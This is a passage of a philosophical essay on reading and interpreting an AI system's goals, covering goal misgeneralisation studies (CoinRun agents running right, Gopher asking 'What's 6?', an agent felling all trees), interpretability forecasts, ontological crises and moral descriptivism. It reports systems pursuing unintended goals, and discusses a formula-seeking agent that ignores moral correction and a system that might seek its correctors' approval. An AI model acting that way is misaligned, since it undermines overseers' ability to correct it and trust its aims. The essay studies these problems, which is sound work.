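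Such an experiment would show how the wording of a request affects the work, but not which concept the system's own goal contains. A triangle-maker might turn both requests into one internal goal and then choose its tools by habit, or it might form two goals and, knowing the geometry, pursue them in the same way.

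## What a match in sense says about untested cases

A proof guarantees that "three-angled" and "three-sided" apply to exactly the same closed polygons, including those nobody will ever draw. Most interpretations of a system's goal have no such proof. A researcher who concludes that a system wants to give true answers, or to collect a coin, has checked finitely many cases and has to infer the rest.

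Suppose the triangle-maker will only ever meet 1,000 different drawings, and a researcher has checked its verdicts on 100 of them. Each of the other 900 verdicts could be yes or no, so 2⁹⁰⁰ extensions fit the results. Most are arbitrary lists that nobody would call a concept, but some are the extensions of simple concepts. If the 100 drawings were all triangles and quadrilaterals, the system's concept could be "three-angled", "having an odd number of angles" or "not four-angled". With either of the last two, the system would accept a pentagon.

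### Why a match in sense reaches further

A match in sense would rule out all these rivals. If the system's concept combines the same parts as ours in the same way, and each part applies to the same things as its counterpart, the two concepts must apply to the same things. A network that checks that a figure is closed, counts its angles and compares the count with three will reject a pentagon even if no one has shown it one.

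Nobody can observe a match in sense over all possible cases either, but researchers can test the network's parts separately. They can set the angle count to 5 and see whether the network rejects the drawing, or use open chains to check that the count follows angles rather than sides. Each result is evidence about every drawing that the part will process, while a verdict on one drawing is evidence about another only if something connects the two.

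Some made-up numbers show what this can add. Suppose the researcher starts out 10 per cent confident that the system's concept matches "three-angled" in sense. Training has already forced every candidate to give the right verdicts on the 100 drawings, so those verdicts don't raise the figure. If systems with other concepts agree with ours on a new drawing 60 per cent of the time, the chance of agreement on that drawing is

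0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

The researcher then runs an intervention that 95 per cent of matching systems would pass, but only 5 per cent of the others. If the system passes, the probability of a match rises to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68,

and the chance of agreement on the new drawing rises to 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.6 ≈ 0.87.

Predicting a network's verdicts on untested cases doesn't require a description that matches its concept in sense. A researcher who wrote "three-sided" for a network that counts angles would still predict every verdict on polygons correctly, because a polygon provably has three sides exactly when it has three angles. The prediction also assumes that the network's parts will keep working as they did in the tests. A network that counts corners in a hundred tidy drawings may do something else with an untidy one.

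### Rival goals that survive training

Researchers have repeatedly found that training fails to rule out rival goals. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that nobody intended, even though its training feedback was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

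Even this result fit more than one goal. The agents might have been heading right, or heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, and further experiments were needed to favour "move right". Success rates can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected 59.13 per cent of the moved coins, but a baseline agent collected 55.50 per cent. The small gap could come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

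Shah, Varma and colleagues found the same thing in a language model in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They gave Gopher, an early model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the two unknown values. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?". The examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever is missing" and the rule "ask something, then answer".

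In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. They prove that training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal if the two goals call for very different behaviour elsewhere and the training method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training. For example, an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct, may learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ for code with subtle faults.

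Training on closed polygons is ambiguous in this sense between "three-angled" and "three-sided", but the theorem gives the triangle-maker's owner no reason to worry if the system meets only these shapes, because the two goals never diverge there. The theorem matters again if the system might also meet open figures, where the goals can diverge.

### Forecasts from inside the network

More recent studies have tried to predict how a system will treat new cases. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and correct nesting, or had neither. A network could therefore learn to count brackets or to check nesting. The two rules give different answers for a closing bracket followed by an opening one, since the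 numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong.

Li and colleagues examined the networks' attention heads, which control which symbols a network draws on, using only strings of the training kind. Some heads tracked the places where a string broke the nesting rule, and networks with such heads usually followed that rule on the new strings. But when the researchers switched heads off, they found that some kinds had been working against the rule. The heads were therefore a good sign that a network followed the rule, even though they didn't carry it out. Finding such a sign also requires many similar networks, which nobody has for a single expensive system.

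More worryingly, a few of the networks judged new strings by the first symbol alone, a rule that would have given wrong answers on half of the negative training strings. They were at least 99 per cent accurate in training, so they can't have relied on that rule there. Someone who correctly described how these networks handled the training strings would therefore have mispredicted how they handled new ones.

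One remedy is to look inside the network again when a new case arrives. Huang, Tao and colleagues did this with language models on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two amounts. Earlier work had found internal variables that the model used to answer correctly, and Huang and colleagues checked whether it still computed them after a change such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. On changed inputs, their best method's average score for predicting which answers would be right was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. This is good evidence that a matching mechanism carries over to new cases, though the check requires the new input. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures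 of generalisation as a significant challenge for current methods.

Forecasts can also start from the training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes they had never seen. Training did not require consistent choices between new objects, but for agents trained without distracting objects, a single ranking per agent predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second. A model with ten variables per agent predicted much of this from the training history alone. However, the agents all shared one network design and one kind of maze, and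 Langosco and colleagues had earlier found a preference for colour over shape. Their agent, rewarded for reaching a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

### Figures that the proof does not cover

The proof that triangles are trilaterals was about straight-sided figures, but it never uses the fact that the sides are straight. Three arcs that meet at three corners also have three sides and three angles. The proof fails when two sides join smoothly, because they then form no corner, and when a side has no ends, as in a circle.

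The table applies three concepts to four figures outside the proof. All three concepts apply to exactly the same closed, straight-sided figures.

| Figure | Three angles | Three straight sides | Three sides, straight or curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chain of four straight sides | yes | no | no |
| Open chain of three straight sides | no | yes | yes |
| Three arcs meeting at three corners | yes | no | yes |
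| Road sign with three straight edges and rounded corners | no | yes | no |

The road sign has six sides if each rounded corner, a short curve, counts as a side. English speakers still call it a triangle, and here their usage fits its three straight sides better than the word's etymology, which refers to angles.

Other descriptions of a triangle fail in other cases. On a globe, a line that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole encloses a figure with three sides and three right angles. A system whose goal was "angles that add up to 180 degrees" would reject this figure because its angles add up to 270.

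How a system extends its concept to new cases depends on what else the concept includes. If the concept is just a count of angles or sides, a system whose goal is three angles will accept the three arcs and reject the road sign, and a system whose goal is three straight sides will do the opposite. If the concept also requires a closed, straight-sided figure, both systems will reject everything in the table, so they will still agree. To predict the new verdicts, a researcher should therefore find out whether the network checks for closure and straightness before asking which count it uses.

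A real system may not apply its old concept so strictly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a 2026 experiment in which an agent in a grid world reliably fetched a key to unlock a door. When the experimenters removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's route. A triangle-maker might similarly pursue whatever looks most like its past successes, and it would then favor the road sign even if it had always counted corners.

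### Replacing the agent's model of the world

The system may also come to describe the world in different terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal assigns a value to each state in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal no longer assigns values to anything in the new model. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model.

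de Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into old ones. Let φ(r | s) be the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state r. If U₀ is the old goal, the new one is

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U₀(r).

The agent chooses φ and a reverse translation so that the two models' predictions of the effects of actions and of the agent's observations match as closely as possible. In the worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that the corridor has five. The best translation found by a computer search matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle location almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The agent therefore still wants the right-hand end. If it had wanted the second location from the left, it would now value the new second location at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5.

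This method can't distinguish "three-angled" from "three-sided". If an agent's old model contains only closed polygons, U₀ is the same function under either goal. De Blanc also requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. Suppose the agent learns about open chains, and φ treats one with four sides and three angles as half triangle and half quadrilateral. The chain's value is then 0.5 under both goals. An agent that counted the chain's angles or sides would value it at 1 if the goal was three angles and 0 if the goal was three sides.

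So whether sense affects the new goal depends on how the agent carries the old one over. Counting again seems more faithful for triangles, but it gives no answer when the new model lacks the things to count, as when the atoms disappear. Translation can still give one, though de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. An agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal over its own sensory inputs, which don't change with the model, but de Blanc objects that its builders care about the world, not a signal the agent might manipulate.

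### Whether wide agreement is enough

An engineer might reply that all this argues for better tests, not for reading senses. If two goals agree over every case the system will meet, the difference between them is harmless, and if they disagree, wider training should expose it. An example from Shah and colleagues supports this view. Their agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields in longer games after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step games experienced stretches without monsters and behaved almost exactly as intended.

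The difference between two concepts doesn't matter when something limits a system to cases where they agree. If the triangle-maker's output passes through a program that can print only closed polygons, we don't need to know whether the triangle-maker counts angles or sides, because a closed polygon has the same number of each.

But a capable system can change its own domain. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. While the agent was clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both meant chopping more. Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most runs and then earned almost nothing for a long time. The agent's own skill, rather than any change the experimenters made to the environment, produced the cases where the goals differed. Systems that invent things will do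 this more often. Testers can't sample inventions that don't exist yet, so evidence about how the goal concept works is useful even when the concept has given the right answer in every tested case.

### Goals without a human counterpart

A match in sense also requires a human concept to match. In a September 2026 paper, Pierucci and colleagues ask whether language models might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, which they call *xeno-representations*. They offer an argument from *cardinality*, the size of infinite sets, in which they treat any set of a network's possible internal states as a property the network could track. A description is a finite string of symbols, and we could put all such strings in one endless list. Georg Cantor proved that if there are infinitely many states, no list can contain every set of them, so some properties have no description.

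The fact that uncountably many of these properties have no description shows much less than it may seem to. The same is true of sets of whole numbers, and that doesn't make arithmetic alien to us. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that no network uses, and that a real network has only finitely many states because it stores numbers to limited precision. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and we could describe each one by listing the states that have it. Most of these descriptions would have to be long, though. Fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions are shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one property in a thousand has a description that short.

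But the properties a trained network computes are among the exceptions. A layer of 1,000 units that store 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states, while a few billion bits might be enough to write down the whole network. The network's weights, with instructions for reading off a unit, describe whatever that unit tracks. The possibility that matters here is that such a description might mean nothing to any human reader. Counting sets can't show whether this ever happens. Pierucci and colleagues leave that question to experiment, and the xeno-representations they catalogue are all hypothetical.

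A hypothetical state might respond to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes a program's result. Researchers might label it "expectation overturned", and that label could fit every test yet be only roughly right. A goal framed in terms of what the state represents would then differ from the label in some unforeseen case. This error is worse than confusing angles with sides, which leaves every verdict on polygons correct. Even without a word for the state, researchers could still locate it, intervene on it and check its activity in new cases, as Huang and colleagues did.

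### Serving ants by the ants' own concepts

Humans may one day be the ones whose concepts are too limited. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", to picture a superintelligent AI that serves us. In one story, humans build bridges and spear anteaters for the ants but never study disease, so they cannot help when one strikes. In another, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the ants. The goals "protect the colony" and "kill nearby anteaters" called for the same actions until someone thought of farming anteaters.

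Stricter matching prevents the farms and also rules out some useful help. Humans limited to actions that ants can recognise turn infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use a fungicide. In another story, the Ant Hill is sacred, so humans fill the galaxy with laboratories that defend the ants and never alter a hill or take an ant into space. This keeps the ants' concept exactly as it was, but the ants can never find out whether they would have liked a slightly different hill on another planet.

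Most people probably want the system to apply their concept where it clearly applies and to ask them about other cases, rather than keep the concept frozen or extend it on its own. We could look at the rounded road sign, for example, and decide whether it will do. Asking stops working in Conitzer's last story, where a council of humans tries to determine what ants would want if they understood relativity. The council sends some of the ants off at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand relativity would no longer be the same kind of creature.

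## Moral concepts and their descriptive equivalents

Many goals people would want a capable system to pursue are framed in moral concepts, such as doing what is right. Nobody has finished working out what these concepts apply to. A system might also pursue the same outcomes under a description with no moral words, such as one about pains and promises. In the 1990s the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that every moral concept has a description of this kind that applies to exactly the same things in every possible case. If Jackson is right, every moral concept belongs to a pair like *triangular* and *trilateral*.

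### Jackson's argument

A *descriptive* predicate is one without moral or evaluative words. In *Comments On Van Roojen*, Jackson and Pettit (1995) suggest identifying the moral and evaluative words first and calling the rest descriptive.

The first premise is that moral differences require descriptive differences. If two acts are alike in every descriptive respect, including their circumstances and effects, either both are right or neither is. Philosophers say that rightness *supervenes* on the descriptive. Moberger notes that this premise is accepted even by most philosophers who think moral properties are quite unlike natural ones.

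Now take some possible right act and describe it completely, including its relations to everything else in its world. Call this description D₁, do the same for every other possible right act, and join the results into one long description:

D = D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

Every right act fits D, because its description is on the list. Every act that fits D is right, because it has the same complete description as some right act, and the first premise rules out a moral difference between them. So "right" and D are necessarily coextensive.

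The last premise is the modal theory of properties, on which necessarily coextensive predicates pick out the same property. It follows that rightness is the property of being D, which is descriptive.

Suppose acts could differ only in whether they save a life and whether they break a promise. There would be four kinds of act. If the only wrong kind were breaking a promise without saving a life, D would list the other three, and we could shorten it to "saves a life or breaks no promise". With 300 such features there would be 2³⁰⁰ kinds, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and real acts can differ in endlessly many ways. D may still have a short equivalent, such as "maximises happiness" if utilitarians are right. But the argument doesn't show that one exists, and it doesn't help us find one, because nobody can list the right acts without already knowing which acts are right.

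Jackson and Pettit state the first premise about whole worlds, saying that worlds exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that this is too weak to make moral and descriptive predicates coextensive. It allows a perfectly symmetrical world in which two people perform mirror-image acts and only one act is right, as long as exactly one is right in every such world. Both acts would fit the same complete description, so no descriptive predicate would apply only to the right one. The version above avoids this by comparing individual acts, as Suikkanen does. Williamson considers such stronger premises more dubious, though a moral difference between two mirror-image acts would be very hard to believe.

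### Objections to the argument

Most critics reject the last premise. In 2014, Daniel Nolan argued that we need hyperintensional accounts of many features of the world, not only of thought and language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nolan includes objective ethics among these features, and gives its own example. Suppose you ought to call your sister because you promised to. You can't call her without being identical to yourself, but it seems false that you ought to call her *and be self-identical*. If so, "ought" distinguishes between necessarily equivalent acts.

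A defender of Jackson could reply that the second claim is true but misleading, because it suggests that you promised to be self-identical. Williamson takes a similar view of hyperintensional theories in general. According to *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, he thinks the examples behind them are largely faulty data, produced by rules of thumb that sometimes mislead us.

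Bart Streumer is the premise's most persistent defender. *Why There Really Are No Irreducibly Normative Properties* (Streumer 2013) replies to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who remained unconvinced by earlier defences. Streumer shares Jackson's worry about absurdly many properties, and he suggests that people who see two properties in a pair like triangularity and trilaterality are confusing properties with concepts. Moberger answers that this suggestion needs independent evidence. Philosophers who dismiss moral intuitions as projected emotions offer an evolutionary explanation of why we have those intuitions, but Streumer has no comparable explanation for intuitions about properties.

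Another objection is that nothing as miscellaneous as D could be a property. "Is a teapot or a prime number" is a predicate, but it hardly seems to name a feature that teapots share with primes. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as a property. Jackson and Pettit count any way things might be as a property, and fitting at least one description on an endless list is a way an act might be.

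Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction*, grants for the sake of argument that "right" and the descriptive predicate D pick out one property, and asks why we should call that property descriptive. Learning that Hesperus is Phosphorus tells us there is one planet where we thought there were two, but not what the planet is like. Chemists learned what water is by examining samples and finding what they had in common. Stratton-Lake argues that if right acts have no descriptive similarity, then rightness is not a descriptive property, even if a descriptive predicate picks it out.

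Streumer accepts that moral properties would have to be descriptive, but argues separately that they can't be, and concludes that there are none. Stratton-Lake replies that if the premises lead to this conclusion, we should give up the modal theory rather than the belief that rape is wrong, since we are far surer of that belief. Jackson had been more cautious than Streumer, calling the reason to identify the properties "strong but not apodictic", meaning short of proof.

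As with triangles, a goal reader does not need to settle this dispute, because *right* and D can be different concepts even if they refer to the same property.

### Moore's open question

A short proof shows that "three-angled" and "three-sided" are equivalent, whereas Jackson's argument shows at most that *some* description is equivalent to "right", without showing which one.

In 1903, G. E. Moore gave a reason to doubt every proposed descriptive equivalent of a moral concept. We can sensibly ask whether an act that maximises happiness is right, but not whether a right act is right. Moore thought that such a question stays open whatever natural property we choose, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property. He called any attempt to define it as one the *naturalistic fallacy*. *G.E. Moore's Open Question Argument Against The Naturalistic Fallacy* (Against Professional Philosophy,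 2022) still argues that this is a fallacy.

Water is the standard counterexample to Moore's open question argument, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O even though it is. As Moberger observes, the argument assumes that grasping a moral concept reveals the nature of the property it picks out. Without that assumption, the open question is evidence of two concepts but not of two properties.

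Jackson can't use this reply as it stands, because on his view the link between "right" and its description follows from what moral words mean, with no need for experiments. *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002) quotes his answer that we can also sensibly doubt the result of a long addition, since we may have made a mistake. This explains how a question can feel open when its answer is already fixed. But people who disagree about what is right often can't settle the matter by checking each other's working, as people with different totals can, because they disagree about what the correct working would be.

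Jackson starts from the moral beliefs that people would hold after thorough debate, then looks for the descriptive properties that would make those beliefs true. But Williamson points out that if the beliefs are undemanding enough to guarantee that something fits them, several different sets of properties may fit. We would then have several candidates for D, and the beliefs would give us no way to choose between them.

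### Finding D inside a system

Suppose a researcher reads a system's goal and finds a long formula about pains, promises, consent and many other things, and that the formula is in fact equivalent to "right". No finite system could store an endless list, so the formula must be one of the shorter equivalents, if any exist. By the equal-ranking argument, this goal ranks outcomes exactly as the goal of acting rightly would. The system therefore acts rightly whenever it applies the formula correctly, but the researcher has no way to know this.

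The obvious check is to compare the system's verdicts with the researcher's. Suppose there is a fact about which acts are right, and the researcher gets 50 out of every 1,000 cases wrong. The table compares three possible systems.

| What the system pursues | Wrong verdicts | Wrong where the researcher is also wrong | Disagreements with the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula equivalent to "right" | 0 | 0 | 50 |
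| A formula nearly equivalent to "right" | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Whatever the researcher would call right | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The first two systems disagree with the researcher equally often. The second disagrees in the 45 cases where only the researcher is wrong and the 5 where only the system is wrong. The third system makes the most mistakes but looks perfect when judged by its agreement with the researcher.

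With enough thought, the researcher might come to side with the first system on all 50 disagreements. A similar review of the second system's disagreements might uncover the 5 mistakes that only the system makes. It would miss the 5 mistakes that the researcher and the system share, because the two agree on those cases.

Even tools that read the system's goal perfectly wouldn't solve this problem, because the difficulty is in ethics. A researcher who understood every step of the triangle-maker could prove that the network accepts all and only three-sided polygons, while one who understood every symbol of the moral formula would still face Moore's question about it.

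The system might instead use the word "right", having learned it from people, which raises the question of what its concept refers to. Suikkanen discusses this challenge for people who believe in non-natural moral properties in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*. If a natural property accompanies each moral one in every possible case, something has to explain why our word picks out the moral one. This is the same problem as deciding whether a network's final state is about angles or sides. If Jackson is right, there is only one property to refer to, and the moral and descriptive terms differ only in sense.

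### Wanting the right thing and wanting to do right

A system might know which acts are right and still not aim at them. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) uses the term "new open question" for the related point that knowing what we ought to do, taken as a matter of fact, does not settle what to do. So we need to distinguish two ways of wanting what is right.

Philosophers mark the difference with the terms *de re* ("about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Quine's example "I want a sloop" can mean that I want a particular sloop, or that I want to own some sloop or other. Similarly, someone who wants to help a neighbour, when helping happens to be right, wants the right thing *de re*. Someone who wants to do whatever is right, and helps the neighbour for that reason, wants the right thing *de dicto*.

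In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that the *de dicto* desire to do what is right is a fetish. This was part of his case against *externalists*, who think that a moral judgement motivates someone only if the person also has a suitable desire. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) describes Smith's example. A lifelong libertarian voter loses an argument with a friend, decides that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and becomes motivated to do so. The old desire to vote libertarian can't explain the change. Smith thought externalists could explain it only by a standing desire to do whatever is right, from which good people would derive all their particular moral desires. But a man who saves his wife only because saving her is right seems to care about the wrong thing. Smith held that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice, and how their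 children and friends are doing.

Smith's own explanation is that judging an act right motivates a person to do it unless they are practically irrational, for instance through weakness of will. Lillehammer objects that this makes it irrational to ignore one's moral judgement even when that judgement is poor.

Kant held that an act deserves moral praise when the agent does it because it is right. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that this view has lost ground in recent years to the view that the agent must act on whatever makes the act right. The fetishism charge is one popular argument for the change.

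Lillehammer replies with cases in which the *de dicto* desire seems admirable. A woman temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She doesn't care just then about her husband's feelings, but she goes home because she knows an affair would be wrong and wants not to do wrong. A father discovers that his son is a murderer and turns him in, knowing the son will be executed. It would be strange to require a good father to *want*, for its own sake, to send his son to his death.

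Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, surveys further replies. Jonas Olson describes the desire to do right as a safety device for when direct concern fails. Sigrun Svavarsdóttir points out that externalists need not claim that this desire is a good person's only basic one. Bosco adds that we don't consider it a fetish to want to do whatever is healthy. These replies defend the desire well as one motive among several, but Smith's complaint would still apply to an agent with no other moral motive.

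### Responding to moral correction

Suppose a *formula-seeker* wants outcomes that fit D, and a *right-seeker* wants to do whatever is right and believes that D describes what is right. If D is exactly equivalent to "right" and the right-seeker is certain of this, the equal-ranking argument applies and the two make the same choices.

A less certain right-seeker behaves differently. Suppose it is 70 per cent confident that the act D favours is right and 30 per cent confident that an alternative is. Success is worth 10 units to either agent, and a perfectly reliable moral adviser charges 1. The right-seeker expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 from acting at once and 10 − 1 = 9 from asking first, so it asks. The formula-seeker expects 10 from acting at once and 9 from asking, so it acts at once. If the adviser endorses the act D favours, both agents do the same right act, but only the right-seeker has paid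 for advice. As with the ruler and the protractor, the agents spend different amounts because their goals differ in sense, even though both goals apply to the same acts.

If D is only nearly equivalent to "right", the adviser will sometimes object to an act that satisfies D. The right-seeker then changes course. The formula-seeker may understand the objection, accept that its act is not right, and perform it anyway, because it never aimed at rightness. It still responds to corrections of fact, but it has no reason to change D. If D counts pain, for example, it will reconsider when someone shows that the act will cause pain it had overlooked.

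An agent that is open to moral correction can also be corrected wrongly. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has been taught that helping a slave escape is wrong, and he believes it, but he helps Jim anyway because Jim is his friend. If he had wanted only to do right, he would have turned Jim in. Whether a machine with that goal acted well would depend on the quality of its moral beliefs and of the people arguing with it.

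Some agents fall in between. Bosco describes a model by James Dreier in which a good person has a second-order desire, a desire *to desire* what is right. When such a person's judgement changes, they gain a new direct desire, such as a desire for the social democrats to win, that doesn't depend on thinking that their winning is right. Correction might work more slowly on such an agent, since it can keep its old attachments after judging them mistaken. Similarly, in Svavarsdóttir's example, a child brought up to be polite to strangers can later care about politeness independently of any wish to be moral.

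In one respect, these agents are easier to tell apart than the triangle-makers. A polygon always has as many angles as sides, so researchers have to separate the two counts by overwriting the system's representation of one. But an agent can believe that an act fits D without believing that it is right, so researchers can separate these beliefs with an ordinary argument. A researcher could persuade the system that some act fitting D is wrong, check that its other beliefs about the act haven't changed, and see whether it still performs the act. Its actions are better evidence than its statements, because a language model can write an apology without changing its goal.

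A system that changes its behavior when corrected might want to do right, or it might want the approval of whoever is correcting it. The researcher should therefore also try an argument with a flaw that the system can spot. A system that wants to do right has a reason to reject the argument and continue as before, while one that wants approval has a reason to change its behavior again.
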